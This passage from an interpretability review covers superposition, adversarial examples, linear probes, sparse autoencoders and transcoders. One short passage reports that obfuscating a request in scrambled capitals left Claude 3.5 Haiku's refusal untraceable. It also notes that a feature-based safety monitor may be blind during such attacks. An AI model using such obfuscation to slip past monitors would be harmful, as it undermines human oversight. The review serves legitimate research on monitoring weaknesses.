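The score compares whole activations, which can be close because they contain the same features. Suppose one activation is f₁ + f₂ and the other is f₂ + f₃, where the three features have equal length and are at right angles to each other. The cosine between the activations is ½ because they share f₂, even though different features don't interfere. When two steps of a question share many features, the model may have trouble combining them only because it confuses the steps, for example by giving the answer to the first instead of the second.

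Limited training could also produce both the small angles and the mistakes. When SCAN models had seen few distinct commands, they grouped words by function, with actions in one cluster and modifiers in another, and did worse on new combinations. Lu and colleagues partly address this by comparing commands within the same model. The pattern generally held among commands of the same length. The score also correlated more strongly with correctness than word frequency or co-occurrence did in 11 of 13 settings. Lu and colleagues had no such counts for the language models' training data, so rare facts could still explain some of those models' results.

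Another test used 75 SCAN models trained on the same data from different random starting points. If the angles predicted errors only because they reflect the data, a ranking based on another model's angles should predict a model's errors as well as the model's own ranking does. On average, a model's own ranking predicted its errors better than 41 of the 74 rankings from other models did, compared with 37 expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008), so the angles contain some information specific to each model. But the advantage is small, and much of the predictive power may come from commands that are hard for all the models.

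The pattern was weaker for the shortest commands, which combine only two concepts. Many errors on these commands seemed to come from mishandling one word, such as translating "jump twice" into three jumps.

None of these experiments changes the angles and checks whether the errors change too. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) studies how reducing the alignment between features helps isolate the effect of intervening on one of them. If a similar change also made a model better at combining the affected concepts, that would be much stronger evidence than a correlation for a causal link between the angles and the errors.

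The direction of the effect may also vary. In OLMo and Qwen, accuracy didn't rise steadily among the 10% of two-hop questions with the highest scores. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of these overlaps may help, like those between related words in the bag-of-words model.

### Interference and adversarial examples

Image classifiers can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) develops a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that superposition makes this possible. On ordinary inputs, few features are active, so a negative bias can suppress the cross-talk. But an attacker can change many features slightly so that their small effects on one target feature add up. The error could then grow from layer to layer, as noise does in the hand-built networks.

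Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy storage models with 100 features in 20 dimensions, varying how often the features were active. Models that packed in more features per dimension were generally easier to attack, but vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs, which suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of packing. Changing how often features are active also changes the inputs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of packing. The toy models have only one bottleneck, so they can't be used to test whether errors build up over layers.

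Gorton and Lewis counted how many SAE entries were active when ResNet18, an image classifier with four main stages, processed ordinary and attacked images. A strong attack increased the number by 12% to 39% at the earlier points they measured and by 179% at the last stage. This fits the idea that interference accumulates, but any disturbance that produces unusual activations might also switch on extra entries.

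In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a linear classifier that compressed its input into fewer dimensions than there were classes. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict which small change to the input would be most effective at causing a mistake. The attacks that a standard search method found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with these predictions. When the classifier had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

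Shared overlaps between concept directions could also explain why an attack on one model often works on another. When correlations in the training data forced the classifiers into nearly the same arrangement of directions, 98% of attacks transferred. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues trained image transformers on ten classes with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had 2 dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded. Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues don't claim it is necessary.

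### Does adversarial training reduce packing?

If superposition makes a network vulnerable to attacks, training the network to resist them might make it pack in fewer features. In Gorton and Lewis's toy models, adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, reduced the number of features per dimension. The models trained without it had about twice as much average interference.

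Gorton and Lewis could only measure superposition indirectly in ResNet18. They found that SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained models more accurately, and they interpret this as a sign of less superposition. But the activations might have become easier to reconstruct for some other reason.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase or decrease the number of effective features. The number fell by up to 60% in networks trained to distinguish ten classes, and rose to as much as double in networks trained to distinguish two. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in later ones. The researchers suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features to a network with spare capacity, but forces a network without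 it to drop some.

This account fits the toy results, where 100 features compete for 20 dimensions, but it doesn't explain some patterns, such as why mild adversarial training sometimes raised the effective-feature count before stronger training lowered it. The ResNet findings are less contradictory than they seem, because the two groups used different images and measured different things. The count ignores the angles between directions, so it can rise without any increase in interference.

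*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces packing by discarding features that attacks easily disrupt. In a toy model with 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones at all four sparsity levels tested. But the design makes this outcome likely, because the strong features have 30 times the amplitude of the weak ones and the allowed attack is 10% of the average size of the whole input. By a rough calculation, the attack is several times larger than any weak feature. Elimadi also limited the experiment to sparsity levels where adversarial training consistently removed more features than ordinary training.

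### Fine-tuning and lost abilities

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task often makes it worse at other things. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation*, attribute this to interference. They argue that narrow training data repeatedly activate the same features together, so the model saves space by merging them. Suppose features a and b start at right angles and the model replaces them with the single direction (a + b)/√2. If a later input contains only a, the merged direction represents it as a/2 + b/2, so b appears at half strength although it is absent. This can raise the score of a token associated with b above that of the correct token.

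Their remedy, AEGIS, adds a penalty during fine-tuning that limits how far the correct token's lead over each competitor can move from its original value on a sample of general text. Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuning with and without the penalty on the same data. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, average accuracy on 44 general benchmarks was 0.429 with the penalty and 0.391 without it for Mistral-7B, and 0.683 with it and 0.668 without it for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on GSM8K also improved.

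These gains support the remedy more than the explanation. Chen and colleagues also counted how often fine-tuning made a competing token overtake the correct one. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, AEGIS reduced these cases from 2.32 million to 1.55 million. But the penalty directly discourages such changes, so the number should fall whatever causes them. To support the explanation, they would have to show that feature directions move closer together during fine-tuning and that the abilities relying on those features suffer most. They measured only token scores and benchmark accuracy.

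The published counts also don't add up. The original model had 18.57 million cases in which a competitor scored higher than the correct token. Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K added 2.32 million and removed 5.75 million, which should leave about 15.1 million, but the paper reports 4.37 million. The counts cover only the top half of competing tokens, so a change in which tokens fall in that half might explain the difference.

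The theory comes from toy models trained to reconstruct their features. Fine-tuning doesn't train a language model to do this, so the same merging need not occur. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) also links forgetting to features competing for limited capacity. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) uses a setting with known features, where researchers can track each feature's strength and its overlap with others as training continues. To make the same measurements in a language model, researchers would first need a reliable way to find its features.

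## Reading one named feature with a linear probe

Researchers often begin with a property they can name, such as whether a statement is true, and train a linear probe to read it from a language model's activations. Interference from other features adds errors to the probe's readings. A probe can also accurately read a property the model never uses, partly because layers that mix features make many combinations of them readable by accident.

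### Reading every combination of features

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide an activation must be for linear probes to read m features. Each feature has its own probe, whose weights stay the same on every input. The readings must be within ε of the correct values for every set of k active features, with strengths between −1 and 1. They proved that a width of order k² log m is enough, and that any choice of directions and probes needs a width of at least order k² log(m/k)/log k.

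Nonlinear decoders need much less width. For suitable directions, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough if the decoder finds the feature strengths with the smallest total size that reproduce the activation. Such a decoder can identify which other features are on and correct for their overlaps, while a linear probe responds to each of them in the same way on every input.

The proof that a width of order k² log m is enough uses random directions with entries of ±1/√d. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so once d exceeds 4 ln m/μ², some choice of directions keeps every overlap below μ. Setting μ to ε/k keeps the total error below ε even if all k active features shift a reading in the same direction, and gives a width of about 4k² ln m/ε².

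The lower bound takes more work because a probe doesn't have to point along its feature's direction:

1. Make an m-by-m table in which row i, column j holds the response of probe i to feature j at strength 1. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the table's rank is at most d because each response is an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors.
2. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon gives a minimum rank for tables with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere. If d is too small, every group of about m/4k features must therefore include a pair in which one feature's probe responds to the other by more than ε/k.
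3. Link every such pair. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of links when every group of a certain size contains at least one. Here it implies that some probe responds by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. Turning on just those k features produces an error above ε, which breaks the requirement.

The argument needs m to be above 5k³/ε², so it applies only when active features are rare.

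Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't avoid the bound. A ReLU can't reverse the order of two readings, so if it separates "on" from "off", a plain threshold does too. A ReLU did reduce the average error over inputs for the two rare features that shared one dimension, but the readout still failed whenever both were on.

### Reading a typical combination

The width grows as k² because the probes may never fail on any combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, instead fixes the set of active features and draws the directions at random. The interference in any reading has a variance of at most k/d, so the chance that it exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2k). Adding up this chance over all m features shows that a width of

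d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

keeps every error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The width now grows as k log m. For 100,000 features and an error below ½, the two formulas give:

| Features on | Width sufficient for every set | Width sufficient for a fixed set, with 99% probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 18,400 | 1,340 |
| 100 | 1.84 million | 13,400 |

With 100 features on, the guarantee for every set is useless at this size, since 100,000 dimensions would give each feature its own.

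The weaker guarantee allows many failures. There are about 10³⁴² ways to choose 100 features from 100,000, so if 1% of these sets fail, there are about 10³⁴⁰ failing sets. A random set would rarely fail, but the features of an ordinary sentence aren't a random set, and an attacker could search for one that fails. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative and notes that nothing guarantees that the directions are uniformly random, as the theorem assumes.

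The errors also differ between active and inactive features. If only one feature is on, nothing interferes with its reading, but the inactive features still pick up noise. When many features are on, the noise is almost the same for both groups, and it matters more that inactive features far outnumber active ones. With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions and 100 of them on at strength 1, the lowest active reading is typically about 0.61 and the highest of the 99,900 inactive readings is about 0.69, so usually no single threshold separates the two groups. Reading one named feature is easier because each token gives at most one chance of a false positive instead of 99,900.

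### An alarm for a rare feature

Suppose a company wants an alarm that goes off when a model's activation contains a particular feature, present in one token in 10,000. This invented, idealised example uses the same 4,096 dimensions, random directions and 100 active features per token. The probe reads along the feature's own direction, so its readings again scatter around 0 or 1, with noise of 0.156.

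| Alarm threshold | False alarms per 10,000 tokens | Real cases missed | Alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | Under 0.1% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 0.008 | 5.4% | 99% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies 99.93% of tokens correctly, and its accuracy would be the same on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. But it produces about seven false alarms for every correct detection, because nearly all tokens lack the feature. Raising the threshold to 0.75 moves it from 3.2 to 4.8 standard deviations above zero. This eliminates almost all the false alarms, but the probe then misses about one in twenty tokens that have the feature.

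Correlated features can undo this improvement. Suppose five related features each overlap the target by 0.1 and appear together on 1% of tokens, nearly always without the target. They raise the reading on those tokens by 0.5, and about 5% of those tokens then pass the 0.75 threshold. This adds five false alarms per 10,000 tokens and reduces the share of alarms that are correct from 99% to 16%.

The number of active features can vary from token to token as well. If one token in a hundred has 400 active features instead of 100, the noise on those tokens doubles, and they add 0.8 false alarms per 10,000 tokens. Rescaling every activation to the same length keeps the noise constant, but it halves the target's reading on the tokens with 400 active features, so the alarm would miss about 95% of the real cases there.

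A probe can learn weights that cancel out related features if its training data includes examples where those features appear without the target. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". With invented numbers, suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8). A probe along the "cat" direction reads 0.6 when only "happy" is on, but a probe with weights (1, −0.75) reads 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy".

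Cancelling the overlap makes the weight vector 1.25 times as long, so it picks up 25% more noise from features at random angles. For smaller overlaps, the increase is small. If the five related features in the alarm example are at right angles to one another, cancelling all of them raises the noise by less than 3% and removes nearly all the false alarms they caused.

A probe can't exactly cancel the interference from all 99,999 other features, because each cancellation puts one condition on its 4,096 weights. Optimising the weights for squared error may not help an alarm either. Shi and colleagues show that for evenly spread directions and uncorrelated features of equal variance, the best linear readouts reduce the squared error by a factor of m/d, or 24 in this example. But these readouts are the features' own directions scaled down by the same factor, so the signal shrinks along with the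 noise. With the threshold scaled to match, the alarm would go off on exactly the same tokens.

### Why random layers make ANDs readable

An accurate probe can still mislead a researcher about what the model does. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough ReLU layer with random weights and no biases lets a linear probe read the AND of every pair of features, provided few features are on at once. The number of neurons required grows as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the allowed readout error. Because the weights are random, a probe can read these ANDs even though the layer was never trained to compute them.

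The readout resembles the one in the AND networks that Newgas trained. It averages the neurons whose weights from the two features have matching signs and subtracts the average of the rest. If the weights follow a standard normal distribution and no other features are on, the averages are:

| Features on | Neurons with matching signs | Neurons with opposite signs | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
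| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When only one feature is on, its weight is equally likely to be positive or negative in both groups, so the groups' averages cancel when subtracted. When both features are on, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel, so the averages differ by about 0.47. Multiplying this difference by about 2.1 gives the AND. Other active features add noise and shrink the difference, so the layer needs many neurons to average over.

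Hänni and colleagues conclude that a direction that explains a large share of a concept's variance, such as 80%, may not be strong evidence that the model uses the concept. Probe accuracy can also mislead because it doesn't measure the gap between the "on" and "off" activations. A probe scores 100% if a plane separates them, however thin the gap. Hänni and colleagues prove that when the gaps for two features are thin enough, even another MLP layer may be unable to make their AND linearly separable.

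### Probes that find XORs of unrelated features

The XOR of two features is on when exactly one of them is on. Rohin Shah suggested that language models make such combinations readable even when they have no obvious use. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, ran experiments meant to disprove this, but they confirmed it.

Marks used LLaMA-2-13B and statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained probes on the layer 14 activation at the final full stop. One probe was trained to predict the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains a negation", a combination with no natural meaning. This probe and the other XOR probes had perfect or near-perfect accuracy on held-out statements. A commenter who tried a different model and dataset got over 90%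 accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR.

Readable XORs could make probes fail on new data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature A on examples where feature B is always off. In those examples, A and the XOR of A and B are identical, so the probe learns to use the directions for both. When B is on in the new data, the XOR is the opposite of A. If activations vary equally along the two directions, their contributions cancel and the probe does no better than chance. If activations vary only a third as much along the XOR direction, and the probe weights each direction by that variation, the XOR contributes a ninth as much as A. The probe then still works when B turns on, though its reading drops from 1.11 to 0.89 (counting A's contribution as 1).

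Marks saw signs of both outcomes. A probe for true statements trained on "Alice:" examples worked well on "Bob:" examples, but a probe trained on plain statements transferred less well to negated ones. The separate features were visible along the first and third principal components, while the XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. Newgas found a similar imbalance in the network trained to compute ANDs. XORs can also be read from its neurons, but the largest readout weight is 13.3 for the XOR, compared with 4 for a single feature. Training that penalises large weights therefore tends to favour the single feature.

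The theorem about random layers is one possible explanation for the XORs. An XOR equals x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂), so a linear probe can read it wherever it can read both features and their AND. Marks tested a version of this idea by shuffling the weights within each of LLaMA's parameter matrices and repeating the experiment, and judged that chance was not the explanation. But shuffling changes every layer at once, including those that bring information about "Alice" to the end of the sentence, so it doesn't test what a nearly random layer would do with features that earlier, trained layers had made easy to read.

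Marks thought the most likely explanation was a different one: the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with the AND, and the probe adds these features up. A commenter suggested that interference alone could make the AND readable. If features A and B share neurons or attention heads, the model may write A slightly differently when B is on. The activation then contains a small extra component that appears only when both are on, and a probe can use it to read the AND. None of these explanations requires any later layer to use the XOR.

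Some models do need to compute XORs. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained small transformers on a grid rule in which each new cell is the XOR of three neighbouring cells. Probe accuracy for the XOR was at chance until the second layer and then jumped to 98.4%. A random layer could also cause such a jump, so the models' outputs are better evidence. Two models predicted held-out cases perfectly, and a polynomial fitted to their behaviour had the large interaction terms that XOR requires.

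### Testing whether the model uses the feature

Researchers first have to rule out that the probe fitted its training labels without finding a feature the model represents. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 entries, and Marks trained on about 2,400 statements, so a linear probe could have fitted almost any labelling of them. Only accuracy on held-out data is informative here, and even that can mislead when the dataset is small. Some of Marks's probes for other properties scored well below 50%, probably because splitting a balanced dataset leaves opposite accidental correlations in the two parts. For example, if most of the training statements about India happen to be true, most of the test statements about India must be false.

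Recent studies combine several controls. *Inside the Loop* (2026) examined transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly to follow a chain of links. It counted a link as readable only if the real probe's held-out accuracy was at least 0.5 higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels, which has no real relation to learn. It also compared the results with those from an untrained model to see how much a probe can read without any learning by the network.

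Neither control shows that the network uses the information. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested whether a ten-layer transformer does so when it computes the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The textbook method is to compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. Three models trained from different starting points averaged 99.83% accuracy on pairs of N and B that were not in the training data.

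Linear probes seemed to find every step of the textbook method, but the intermediate values were also fairly readable in untrained networks, in some cases almost as readable as in trained ones. In trained networks, at the token that holds D, the probes explained essentially all of the variance of B^D and 96% of the variance of the quotient, both before and after rounding. At the output, they explained 94% of the variance of the answer. Linear regressions on N, B and D themselves explained only 25% to 50%.

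Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the D token through attention. Blocking this attention in every layer reduced accuracy to 32%, so the model needs it. Blocking it only in the last six layers had almost no effect, although the quotient was still highly readable in those layers.

A more specific test used activation patching, which replaced the information on this route with information from another prompt and left the rest of the computation alone. If the route carried the quotient, the answer should change whenever the other prompt had a different N, B or D. When only N or only B differed, the model kept its original answer every time. When only D differed, it switched to the other prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. So although the activation at the D token contained the quotient, the model used only D from it to produce the output.

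A search for the most important connections gave a similar result. With about 20% of the attention connections in place, the models still had 93% accuracy, and the routes for N, B and D stayed mostly separate until they reached the output. The experiments show that a probe found a plausible intermediate value in a place where the tested route didn't use it, but they don't rule out that the model computes a quotient at the output positions.

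A feature with no effect on the next token may still have another purpose. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) retrained small transformers with the same random seed and data order, and measured how each training step affected the directions that probes had found. It separated three sources of influence: predicting the next token, preparing information for later tokens, and sharing weights between positions. An intervention that measures only the next prediction could miss a feature's use in preparing information for later tokens.

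Researchers can also add a vector to the activation and see how behaviour changes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that they have done this with directions found by probes. But a probe's weights may not be the right vector to add. In the example with "cat" and "happy", adding the probe's weights, (1, −0.75), raises the amount of "cat" in the activation by 1.56 and lowers "happy" by 0.94, so a change in the model's behaviour could come from either feature. This happens because the −0.75 that keeps "happy" from affecting the probe's output also reduces "happy" when the weights are added to the activation. Adding the direction for "cat" itself, (1, 0), raises "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged.

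## Reading many features with sparse dictionaries

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of linear probes when they want to list all the features in an activation at once, including ones nobody thought to look for. An SAE has to identify which of its thousands of overlapping directions are present, and interference causes mistakes.

### How two overlapping directions mislead an encoder

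An SAE processes an activation h in three steps:

1. The encoder computes one reading for every dictionary entry, z = E(h − b) + c, where E is a matrix and b and c are constant vectors.
2. A threshold sets most of the readings to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest, while a JumpReLU SAE keeps every reading above a level learned for that entry.
3. The dictionary rebuilds the activation from the remaining readings, ĥ = Dz + b. Each column of D is one entry's direction.

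The training loss is |h − ĥ|² plus a sparsity penalty, which a TopK SAE doesn't need because k is fixed.

Suppose the encoder reads along the earlier directions for "cat", (1, 0), and "happy", (0.6, 0.8), and both entries have a threshold of 0.7.

| True strengths (cat, happy) | Readings | After the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0.6 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.2 | 1.12, 0.8 | 1.12, 0.8 |

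In the first row, the threshold removes a false reading of 0.6. Without it, the SAE would rebuild (1, 0) as (1.36, 0.48). *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives the general form of this error. If the encoder reads along the true directions, one active feature switches on every entry that overlaps it positively, and each entry adds its own direction times the overlap to the error. But the same threshold also removes the reading for "happy" in the second row, where "happy" is active at half strength. In the third row, "cat" raises the reading for a weakly active "happy" above the threshold, and the SAE gives "happy" four times its true strength.

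As with the earlier probe for "cat", weights that cancel the overlap would give the correct readings in all three rows, and the threshold could then be much lower. Training can find such weights for a few features, but when features greatly outnumber dimensions, the limits on linear readouts prevent it from cancelling every overlap.

### Missed, merged and split features

The sparsity penalty causes errors of its own. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) derives them for a dictionary whose entries are all at right angles, so there is no interference. A penalty of λ per unit of strength lowers every reading by λ/2 and removes any reading below λ/2. If λ is 0.4, a feature with a strength of 1 reads as 0.8, and one with a strength of 0.15 disappears. TopK avoids this shrinkage, but it misses most of a signal spread over many weak directions. If the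 signal is spread evenly over 2,304 directions and k is 20, the SAE captures only about 7% of its energy.

Sparsity also favours merging features that occur together. If "cat" and "happy" were always on together at strength 1, two separate entries would have a total strength of 2. A single entry along their sum would rebuild the activation equally well with a strength of 1.79, so the penalty would be lower whether it counts entries or adds up their strengths.

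Larger dictionaries tend to split features, because a specialised entry can replace several general ones. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 entries, and found that 57% of the entries in the smaller one had more than one close match in the larger. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Specialised entries can also leave a general one inactive on the cases they cover. For example, a feature for US cities may be inactive for New York and Los Angeles.

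A low reconstruction error doesn't rule out any of these problems. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs can perfectly rebuild a signal that lies along a single direction v. For example, an SAE can use two entries at 80 degrees to v, tilted to opposite sides so that their sideways parts cancel. Another SAE can do the same with a different sideways direction. Both have zero error, but their entries overlap by only 0.03 with each other's and by 0.17 with v. (The strengths would be almost three times too large, so a penalty on total strength would discourage this solution, but TopK doesn't have one.)

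Standard evaluations may not detect this. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several tests. A good score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

### What the SAE leaves out

The difference between an activation and its reconstruction is often called dark matter. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well a linear function of the original activation predicts this difference. They used existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitted the linear functions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000.

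The squared length of the reconstruction error was highly predictable, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained in most cases. The full error vector was harder to predict, with 15% to 72% of its variance explained, and typically about half. Shrinkage accounts for only some of this predictability. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation.

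If a dictionary has no entry for a feature, that feature's contribution stays in the reconstruction error, and a linear map can often predict it from the activation. The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, which is consistent with missing features being a cause. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that even an optimal dictionary can omit a feature, for instance if the feature varies widely while every existing entry is inactive. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies the same prediction test to SAEs trained on text from a single domain.

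In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active entries stayed the same. False activations could contribute to it, because they appear and disappear as readings cross a threshold, which a linear function can't reproduce. But when Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for a good combination of entries, total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5% and the unpredictable part hardly changed. So either encoder mistakes are a small part of it, or the search makes the same mistakes.

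They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its entries were slightly harder to interpret. This suggests that the unpredictable part contains fewer ordinary features, though the difference is small. Restoring either part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. SAE outputs from the preceding layer's attention and MLP explained at most about 10% of the total error.

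### Replacing several layers at once

A small error in one layer can make a model much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier test in which reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million entries replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4. The model's loss rose to the level it had reached after 10% of its training compute.

When researchers replace several layers, each replacement also receives the errors of earlier ones. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and a loss of 2.71 nats. They trained a separate transcoder for each MLP, using three methods that all aimed to preserve the model's final output.

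| Inputs during training | Rise in loss under the same conditions | Rise in loss under different conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original activations, one MLP replaced at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |
| Original activations, all four replaced | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 when errors pass between layers |
| Activations containing earlier transcoders' errors | 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 on original activations |

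Four times the rise for one MLP is 0.52 to 0.76, so the combined damage in the first row is close to the sum of the separate effects or somewhat larger. That is much milder than the runaway errors in the rounding network, though errors have only four layers in which to build up.

The other two rows are more worrying for interpretation because they show that these transcoders work well together but fail when the inputs change. The transcoders learned during training to compensate for one another's errors, so the set can reproduce the model's output without each one reproducing its own layer's computation. Bushnaq and colleagues propose splitting the weight matrices into simple parts instead. Their method raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all three conditions, so it is more stable than the transcoders but not always more accurate.

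Image models show similar problems. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing the last few layers of an image classifier with substitutes kept its performance close to the original's, but replacing every layer for every part of the image did not. *DifFRACT* (2026) tests an image generator with all 32 MLPs replaced, because small errors can add up over its 16 layers and four generation steps.

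### Features that span several layers

Separate dictionaries for each layer may list the same feature many times. They may also miss a feature that the model builds up across several layers.

A crosscoder uses one list of feature strengths for several layers. Each layer has its own encoder, and the crosscoder sums the encoders' outputs before applying a threshold like an SAE's. Each layer also has its own dictionary, so a feature can have a different direction and size in each layer. When Anthropic researchers trained crosscoders, most features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually in the layers around it. Several layers may build such a feature together, or one layer may write it and the next amplify it.

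The cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues used rebuilds MLP outputs instead of activations. Because its features can write to every later layer as well as their own, the reconstructed output of the MLP at layer l is

ŷₗ = Σⱼ≤ₗ Dⱼₗ zⱼ,

where zⱼ holds the feature strengths at layer j and Dⱼₗ holds their output directions for layer l. As *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, this helps distinguish new features from those carried forward from earlier layers.

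The extra connections add many parameters. The small model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 17 MLPs, so its cross-layer transcoder needs 153 of the matrices Dⱼₗ, while separate transcoders would need 17. With 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token, the cross-layer transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 30 million features and 235 active per token.

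When the cross-layer transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the small model, the model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made the test hard by choosing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a transcoder version of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from its own task, so the two rates aren't comparable.

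Cross-layer transcoders also make explanations shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version replaced with features in layer 1. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the original model works this way, the shorter explanation leaves out part of the model's mechanism.

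The benefit may depend on the type of model. In the image classifiers mentioned above, cross-layer and separate transcoders performed about equally well. Results can also vary greatly between cross-layer transcoders. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used them to steer language models towards a different word in a poem, and the size of the effect depended more on the transcoder than on the language model. The target word's probability reached 0.48 to 0.85 with one group of transcoders but never exceeded 0.000005 with another.

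### Error nodes

An attribution graph has to explain what the original model did, so a substitute that gives a different answer half the time isn't good enough. Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute separately for each prompt. For every layer and token, they add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's as a constant. They also hold the attention pattern and normalisation at their original values. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

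These constants are the error nodes. They influence later features, but nothing in the graph influences them, so an explanation can't be traced back past one. Two scores measure how often this happens. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens.

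On an example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The gap in replacement scores is probably due mostly to the cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths, which give errors fewer chances to enter. On another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If error nodes take 20% of the influence at each step, 60% remains after 2.3 steps. If they take 22%, 40% remains after 3.7 steps. Both results are close to the measured replacement scores.

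Sometimes the error nodes hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text of this kind. Attackers have good reason to use such text, so a safety monitor based on these features could be least informative during an attack.

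Error nodes also don't guarantee that the corrected model works like the original, because their values are fixed. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably in later layers. The effects diverged more in size than in direction, especially with larger dictionaries.

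### Retraining a model to reduce overlap

Researchers can change the model so that its features overlap less, instead of finding better ways to read overlapping features. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf tested whether reducing the overlap makes it easier to change one feature without disturbing the rest.

They begin with a bound on the harm from overlap. Imagine an ideal model without interference, and compare its output probabilities with the real model's after an intervention on one feature. Averaged over features, the expected squared difference is at most

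½‖A‖²(m − 1)μ(kσ² + δ²).

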